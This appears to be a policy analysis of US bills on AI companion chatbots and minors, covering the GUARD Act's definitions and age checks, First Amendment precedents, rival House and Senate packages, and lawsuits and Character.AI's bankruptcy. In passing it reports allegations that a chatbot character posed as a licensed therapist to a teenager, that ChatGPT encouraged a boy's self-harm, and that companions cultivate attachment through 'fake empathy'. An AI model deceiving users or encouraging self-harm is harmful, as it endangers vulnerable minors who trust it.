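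The reported text removes the age check for ordinary chatbots, and a tutoring chatbot does not simulate a sustained relationship just by praising a student's algebra. It is less certain whether a cartoon owl tutor that remembers the child's name, asks about her week and stays in character all year would simulate one.

A role-play character app is a companion under both versions because its characters have lasting identities, present themselves as fictional people and often profess affection. The reported text could also cover gentler uses. After the rewrite, EFF gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. A storyteller with a fixed character would probably count if it built up a relationship with the child.

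A shop's customer-service bot may fall outside the bill entirely. Both versions exclude software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. A bot that can only track parcels and arrange returns should be excluded. A bot built on a general language model might not be, since customers can often get it to discuss other subjects. The first version would have made the shop check the age of every customer who used such a bot. Under the reported text, the shop would probably need only to provide the disclosures, including a notice that the bot does not offer psychological services.

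EFF warns that a customer-service bot could still count as an AI companion if it sympathises with an upset customer. This seems unlikely when the interaction ends once the customer gets a refund, but an express exemption would remove the doubt. The Congressional Research Service notes that the CHAT Act, a House bill on companion chatbots, has one.

The rewrite leaves the most doubt about general assistants such as ChatGPT, and it may have widened the definition for them. Many people use these assistants as companions. The assistants can recall earlier conversations, and many will discuss emotional subjects. Suppose a 16-year-old tells ChatGPT about her parents' divorce every night for a month. Under the first version, OpenAI could have argued that it had not designed ChatGPT to simulate friendship. That argument would help less under the reported text, because ChatGPT "engages in interactions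 involving emotional disclosures from the user".

OpenAI would have to argue instead that sympathetic answers do not simulate a relationship or an emotional interaction. This is hard to judge because "sustained" may describe only the relationship, in which case a single tearful conversation might be enough. The bill also leaves unclear whether one user's habits would make the assistant a companion for everyone. The definition applies to chatbots rather than individual conversations, so a strict reading would require age checks for all the assistant's users. A company might respond by making its assistant deflect personal disclosures, which could leave a distressed teenager with less help.

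This uncertainty affects one of the cases that prompted the bill. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, so the ban might not have stopped him from using it. The self-harm offence would cover ChatGPT either way.

### The case for a ban

Hawley argued for "bright-line rules" when he introduced the bill, saying that chatbots develop relationships with children through "fake empathy" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). A ban can take effect before a child is hurt, while a lawsuit requires an injury and proof of its cause. A ban also doesn't depend on companies restraining themselves. Blumenthal told the committee he was "done with 'trust us'" (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*).

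The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) reported that more than 400 parents wrote to the committee before the vote, and that Maria Raine and Megan Garcia watched it in person. The group also said that Character.AI was already limiting minors' access to companions. If so, at least one large company finds such limits workable.

Some of the sponsors' figures are weaker than they sound. Hawley said that more than 70 percent of American children were using "these AI products", and Senator Chris Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Common Sense Media's similar figure includes any teenager who has ever tried an AI companion. The Congressional Research Service reports that in a 2025 survey by the same group, 12 percent of teenagers said they used companions for emotional or mental health support.

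Research on the effects of AI companions is also mixed. One study the service describes found that companions reduced users' loneliness for short periods over a week. Another found that lonelier people spent more time with chatbots and became lonelier. The long-term effects are not well understood. Senators could reasonably act on severe cases before better studies are available, but this uncertainty makes it harder to justify the same rule for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old.

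### Objections, and which ones the rewrite met

Early critics objected to the bill's breadth. EFF warned in its first critique that the bill could cover search-engine summaries and research tools. Fight for the Future (2026), another digital-rights group, predicted ID checks on every social media platform. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, imagined people having to identify themselves to use a fast-food restaurant's website. The revised bill addressed most of this criticism by requiring accounts and age checks only for AI companions. EFF acknowledged the improvement but still opposed the bill.

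The rewrite did much less to protect privacy and anonymity. EFF objects that an age-verification system has to establish who a person is, so a company could link private conversations to a real name. The danger is particularly serious with AI companions because people tell them things they would not tell anyone else. EFF also notes that millions of Americans have no current government ID, and that some people, such as abuse survivors and undocumented immigrants, avoid services that require it. An app store could reduce the privacy risk by confirming only that a user is an adult, though someone would still hold the underlying record.

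NetChoice warns that stores of identity data attract criminals. The bill's limits on keeping data help, but as EFF notes, repeated checks require companies to either keep the documents or collect them again. NetChoice exaggerated in *Senate Judiciary Should Oppose Digital ID Mandate for Chatbots* when it said that users would have to verify their identity each time they used a service.

Parents have no say under either version, and EFF, NetChoice and ITIF all object to this. A mother who thought a companion would help her shy son practise conversation could not approve one. Supporters can point to Jane Doe, whose parental controls did not protect her son, though her case does not rule out sensible exceptions by other parents.

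The higher fines strengthened another objection. EFF fears that small developers will block minors or remove conversational features rather than risk $250,000 per violation. Its worry about overblocking is reasonable while the status of general assistants remains unclear, though it wrongly suggests that state officials could also collect these fines. The Attorney General might clarify the definition through regulations, if the rewrite's new limits on rulemaking allow it.

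ITIF also objects that the bill would leave companies facing a patchwork of state laws. It describes the clause preserving those laws as part of the amended bill, but the introduced version had the same clause.

### The First Amendment

Blumenthal warned the committee to expect a lot of talk about the First Amendment. A court would first have to decide whether conversations with an AI companion are protected speech. Judge Conway left that question open but let Character.AI invoke its users' First Amendment rights. FIRE argues that the Constitution protects both a chatbot's developer and the user who writes the prompts. A challenger could therefore rely on users' rights even if a court held that the company had none of its own.

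The court would then choose a test. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that a law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest, and most laws fail it. Intermediate scrutiny requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law targets speech for its subject or message, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026).

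*Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026), by a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that banning companions for minors restricts content and would fail strict scrutiny. The government would answer that a companion can discuss any topic, and that the bill regulates a simulated relationship rather than a message. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted similar reasoning about a Florida social media law because the law defined platforms by "a form of expression, not a subject matter". The government's argument is weaker here because the reported definition covers responses "suggesting affection or attachment", and a judge would have to read what the chatbot wrote to apply those words.

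*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* is the best precedent for the bill's supporters. On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires certain pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages (SCOTUSblog's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*). Under settled law, states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them. Because minors had no right to receive the speech Texas was restricting, Justice Clarence Thomas treated the age check as only an incidental burden on adults and applied intermediate scrutiny. The law met that standard because it used established methods of checking age.

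This reasoning could support age checks on a sexual role-play app, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot that consoles a teenager about a failed exam, because that conversation is not obscene, even for minors. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* contends that the ruling extends well beyond pornography, while NetChoice reads it narrowly. NetChoice has the stronger argument. Thomas also wrote that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification", as SCOTUSblog reported, but this helps the bill only if Congress may bar minors from companions.

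Courts have since divided over laws that limit minors' access to social media. The Congressional Research Service found that most federal trial courts have ruled against the states, but several appeals courts have been more receptive. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce its law during an appeal. It also rejected a challenge to Georgia's law in October 2026, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). The Sixth Circuit rejected a broad challenge to an Ohio law, and NetChoice was preparing to take that case to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

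The Supreme Court left a Mississippi law in force during litigation, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law's challengers would probably win. In July 2026, while lawsuits continued, the court let Texas enforce a law requiring minors to have a parent's permission to download most apps (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). Neither order settled whether the law it concerned was constitutional.

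The GUARD Act is stricter than these state laws, which could matter in court. Florida bans accounts only for children under 14 and lets parents consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. The Eleventh Circuit stressed that the law did not restrict older teenagers. The Georgia, Ohio, Mississippi and Texas laws allow parental consent. The GUARD Act would bar everyone under 18 from AI companions, even with parental consent. The ban would probably fail strict scrutiny, because a challenger could propose parental consent or mandatory crisis protocols as less restrictive alternatives. It would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, especially with good evidence that companions harm older teenagers.

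The rest of the bill is legally stronger. Courts often let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts, and a notice that a chatbot is not human easily qualifies. The notice disclaiming psychological services is more awkward for a product such as Wysa, which guides users through therapy exercises. The self-harm offence became easier to defend when the rewrite removed "encourages" and "promotes". A trial court had found that Arkansas failed to justify a law imposing liability for exposing minors to online content that promotes suicide. Hawley's substitute also added a severability clause, so the disclosures and criminal offences could remain in force even if a court struck down the ban.

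## What became of the two bills by December 2026

The GUARD Act got further than the AI LEAD Act, but it appears to have stopped at the Senate's calendar, the list of bills ready for debate. The Senate listed it there on 11 May 2026 as No. 406, with no vote. H.R. 8623, a House companion, went to two House committees on 30 April, the day it was introduced, and seems to have stayed there. The AI LEAD Act has no recorded action since its referral to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025, even though Durbin was that committee's senior Democrat.

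### Why a bill approved 22–0 can stall

In practice, the majority leader, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, decides whether the Senate debates a bill, even if a committee has approved it unanimously. Hawley demanded that Thune hold an immediate vote on the GUARD Act and threatened to force one if necessary, Fox News reported. Hawley had few good ways to force a vote.

The quickest way to pass a bill is by unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to pass it on the spot and it passes if nobody objects. Senator Chris Murphy, who also backs the GUARD Act, tried this on 30 September with an unrelated bill to keep immigration agents away from school bus stops, but a single Republican blocked it (Murphy, *Murphy Pushes for Senate Passage of Bill Protecting Children from ICE*, 2026). The GUARD Act could pass this way only if no senator objected, including those with rival chatbot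 bills.

Thune could bring the bill up despite an objection, but ending debate on most legislation takes 60 votes. In July 2026 a motion to begin debate on the annual defence bill failed, with 50 votes for and 46 against, because Democrats opposed to the war in Iran withheld their support, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats block defense policy bill in protest of renewed Iran war* (2026). A bill that 22 senators of both parties had just approved could probably get 60 votes. Floor time is the harder problem, because a contested bill may need one 60-vote motion to start debate and another to end it, and each can take several days.

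Overwhelming support in one chamber does not guarantee that a bill will become law. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make social media companies design their platforms with children's safety in mind, passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024 and then stalled in the House. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting people sue over AI-generated intimate images of them. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the House had still not taken up that bill by mid-November.

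By September, Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a separate bill, S. 2938, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. (The AI LEAD Act is S. 2937.) House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess lasting until after the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

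A sponsor who cannot get a separate vote on a bill can try to put it inside a larger one. The Daily Signal described the GUARD Act as a critical part of the TRUMP AI Act, a broader proposal from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. But this route ties the chatbot ban to a bigger fight over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for federal age verification, a bill on digital replicas, and KOSA. Blackburn was working with the White House on a children's safety package that might override some state AI laws. The Senate had already overwhelmingly rejected one attempt at broad preemption. A senator could support the GUARD Act, which preserves stronger state protections, but vote against a package that removed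 them.

### The House package

The House passed its own chatbot rules on 29 June 2026 as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. The vote was 267–117, eleven more than the two-thirds that the fast-track procedure required. The package combines many online-safety proposals, and one part of it, the SAFE BOTs Act, deals with chatbots. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), a company would have to:

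- tell a minor that the chatbot is an AI system, at the start of the first interaction and whenever the minor asks;
- give the minor details of a suicide and crisis hotline whenever the minor brings up suicide;
- have reasonable policies to ensure that the chatbot suggests a break after three hours of uninterrupted use;
- have reasonable policies on sexual exploitation and on the promotion of gambling, drugs, tobacco and alcohol;
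- stop the chatbot from falsely telling a minor that it is a licensed professional.

These duties protect only users under 17, and they apply only if the company knows, or should have known, that the user is a minor. The package requires age verification for pornographic websites but not for chatbots. It also exempts services whose chat function is incidental to their main purpose, so most shops would avoid the uncertainty they face under the GUARD Act.

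The House bill differs from the GUARD Act most clearly in the cases that started the debate. It would have prohibited the chatbot character that allegedly posed as a licensed therapist with Sewell Setzer, but Setzer could still have used the app. It would have required ChatGPT to give Adam Raine hotline details every time he brought up suicide, rather than several times, but its required policies do not cover encouraging self-harm, which the family says ChatGPT went on to do. The three-hour rule is also weak, because a teenager who talks to a companion for two and a half hours, stops for dinner and starts again would not trigger it.

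The package also orders a four-year federal study of chatbots and minors' mental health. A court weighing a ban on companion chatbots would want such evidence, but the results would come long after the current products had been replaced.

The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the package, and the FTC could seek civil penalties. States could set stricter rules, because the package overrides only state laws that conflict with it. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) calls this a "federal floor" and notes that the package expressly preserves state tort and product liability law. Suits like Garcia's could therefore continue.

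A bipartisan group of 45 state attorneys general had warned in May that the KIDS Act could limit their power to enforce stronger protections. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez voted no because of that concern, according to POLITICO's *Kids’ safety package wins House approval* (2026). The June compromise, reached after the attorneys general's warning, greatly reduced that risk because it lets states adopt tougher rules and leaves out any general preemption of state AI laws.

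### Why senators called it "toothless"

In August, Blackburn told the Senate Commerce Committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, which she called "toothless" and "a pale imitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several other senators had attacked the package in the same terms.

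Blackburn was talking about KOSA, which has separate House and Senate versions. The Senate version includes a "duty of care", which would require platforms to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features so as to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors. The House version removes that duty and instead requires platforms to adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" that address the harms. A regulator could argue under the Senate text that an endlessly scrolling feed was itself careless, while under the House text the platform could answer that it has a sensible policy on compulsive use and follows it. A policy that exists only on paper would not comply with the House text, but that text does not directly require a safer design.

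Blumenthal, who co-sponsors KOSA and the GUARD Act, urged the House to reject the package. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, did too, objecting to passing "bad legislation with a good title". The Center for Democracy and Technology, however, opposes the duty of care missing from the package. It told the committee that such a duty is "likely unconstitutional" and would encourage censorship and age checks, K-12 Dive reported.

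This dispute has little to do with chatbots. The House version of KOSA covers platforms that exist primarily to share user-made content and that let users find and follow one another. ChatGPT does not fit that description, but Character.AI comes closer because its users create and share characters. The House chatbot rules can fairly be called toothless, because a company could follow all of them and still offer a 12-year-old an AI boyfriend.

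### The Senate Commerce Committee's alternatives

The Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote on 5 August, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. They were the Senate's KOSA and three bills on AI. A fifth bill, requiring age checks on pornography sites, did not advance because the committee lacked a quorum after a 15–13 vote (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

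The most direct rival to the GUARD Act is the CHATBOT Act, from Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. As introduced, it limited chatbot use by children under 13 and required companies to offer family accounts that let parents read their children's conversations and set time limits, but it did not require companies to verify ages. Cruz said it would "put parents in charge". The committee amended the bill before approving it.

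| | GUARD Act, as reported | House KIDS Act, chatbot rules | CHATBOT Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors covered | Under 18 | Under 17, if the company knows or should know | Under 13 |
| AI companions | Barred | Allowed, with notices | Allowed, with limits |
| Age checks for chatbots | Required for companions | Not required | Not required |
| Parents' role | None | None in the chatbot rules | Can read chats and set time limits |
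| State law | Preserves laws at least as protective | Overrides conflicting laws; states may go further | Overrides conflicting laws; states may protect under-13s |

EFF had criticised the GUARD Act for shutting parents out, but in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) it also objected to the CHATBOT Act's form of parental supervision. The positions are compatible, since a group can want parents to have a choice without wanting Congress to design it. Supervision may also fail in practice, because a child who lies about her age may never enter a family account, and one whose parents are the problem may stop asking for help if they can read what she writes. The version Cruz introduced would not have helped Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died.

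The other two AI bills are narrower. The Youth AI Privacy Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Edward Markey, concerns young people's privacy when they use AI. The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act covers toys with built-in AI. Legis1 reported that one such toy, made by FoloToy, produced inappropriate content in tests and was temporarily withdrawn from sale.

Senators introduced more bills over the summer. On 23 June John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act, a federal framework for chatbot safety, privacy and parental control. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) gives its number as S. 4855. According to Curtis, Cruz included several of its ideas in the CHATBOT Act. On 30 July Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced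 a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The Kim–Husted bill is perhaps the most interesting compromise among these, because it targets the conduct the parents complained about without barring teenagers from companion chatbots. But each new proposal also gives senators another reason to wait. Someone who says they support protecting children from chatbots can now mean a ban, a parental dashboard or a notice.

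### Liability in smaller pieces

None of the packages includes the AI LEAD Act's central idea, a federal right to sue AI developers. Legislators continued to pursue liability in other bills. An Illinois bill, SB 3502, uses definitions similar to the AI LEAD Act's. Hawley and Murphy put forward a bill on AI agents in October 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted one called the CLAIM Act.

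Durbin and Hawley themselves turned to narrower measures. On 16 November they introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration clauses, agreed before a dispute arose, in cases where a minor was harmed online. Jane Doe's family had faced such a clause, a problem the AI LEAD Act addresses only indirectly. As Mollenkamp describes it, the bill could cover a case like Doe's. It would not create a new ground for suing, so a family would still have to rely on state law.

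At a hearing the next day about the gaming platform Roblox, the law professor Myriam Gilles explained why a 2022 statute ending forced arbitration for victims of sexual assault was not enough. Roblox has argued that the statute covers only completed physical assaults and does not apply to platforms. A chatbot company could make the same argument, and its case would probably be stronger because no human assaulted the child. Gilles said that without a ban on forced arbitration clauses, a right to sue may be "a right in name only".

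A second Durbin–Hawley bill has come closer to passage. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Senators included it in a manager's amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. A manager's amendment is a bundle of changes put forward by the senators in charge of a bill. Congress normally passes a defence bill every year, which makes it attractive to senators who want to attach other measures. The measures Mollenkamp reported in the bundle did not include the AI LEAD Act or the GUARD Act.

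The exploitation bill requires recklessness, while carelessness can be enough for liability under the AI LEAD Act. The exploitation bill also would not help a parent whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide, unless the case involved sexual abuse.

### Character.AI, the settlements and the states

On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The company accepted, for its own app, something close to the restriction that critics of the GUARD Act call excessive. Several families were suing the company at the time, and its decision did not bind its competitors.

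Character.AI and Google did not announce the terms of their January 2026 settlement in principle with Garcia and other families. A settlement can give a family money and spare it years of litigation, but it also means that no jury will decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court will review Judge Conway's ruling that the app was a product for some purposes. Other families can still cite that ruling, but judges elsewhere are free to disagree with it. The Raines' case against OpenAI was separate.

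Character.AI announced bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that the service would keep running and that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of under-18s.

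The bankruptcy exposes a weakness in relying on lawsuits, because bankruptcy normally freezes claims against a company and leaves injured people competing with other creditors for whatever is left. The AI LEAD Act's rule on insolvent developers would help if another business had licensed the chatbot, but Character.AI both developed and operated its app. Families suing such a company would also need a solvent defendant, as Garcia had in Google, or an insurer. A ban on minors using companions does not depend on the company's ability to pay, although collecting fines does.

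States meanwhile kept making their own rules, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) reported in June. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, but it does not bar minors. Washington State lawmakers took up a companion chatbot bill in 2026.

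McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies have tried to shape these laws to exempt some of their key products. The GUARD Act's drafters also had to decide whether to exempt general assistants such as ChatGPT. A law limited to apps sold as companions would be easier to defend in court, but it would not cover ChatGPT, which Adam Raine used.

### The end of this Congress

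Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the Judiciary Committee's 22–0 vote for the GUARD Act does not carry over to the next Congress. A sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill under a new number, and the committee would have to approve it again, although members who already know a text can move faster the second time.

The GUARD Act should easily find sponsors, because Hawley and Blumenthal both remain in the Senate. The AI LEAD Act will lose Durbin, who is retiring. He told the Roblox hearing, "I have a few weeks left in my service," and urged Congress to pass the defence bill. Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act, but he would need a new Democratic partner.

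He would probably need that partner to lead. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, so from January they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. That may help a bill that lets people sue companies, and it makes broad preemption of state law less likely. Democrats may also reopen the House package. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called the KIDS Act "a good first step" in June but said he would write it differently, adding that "we're not in the majority". Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
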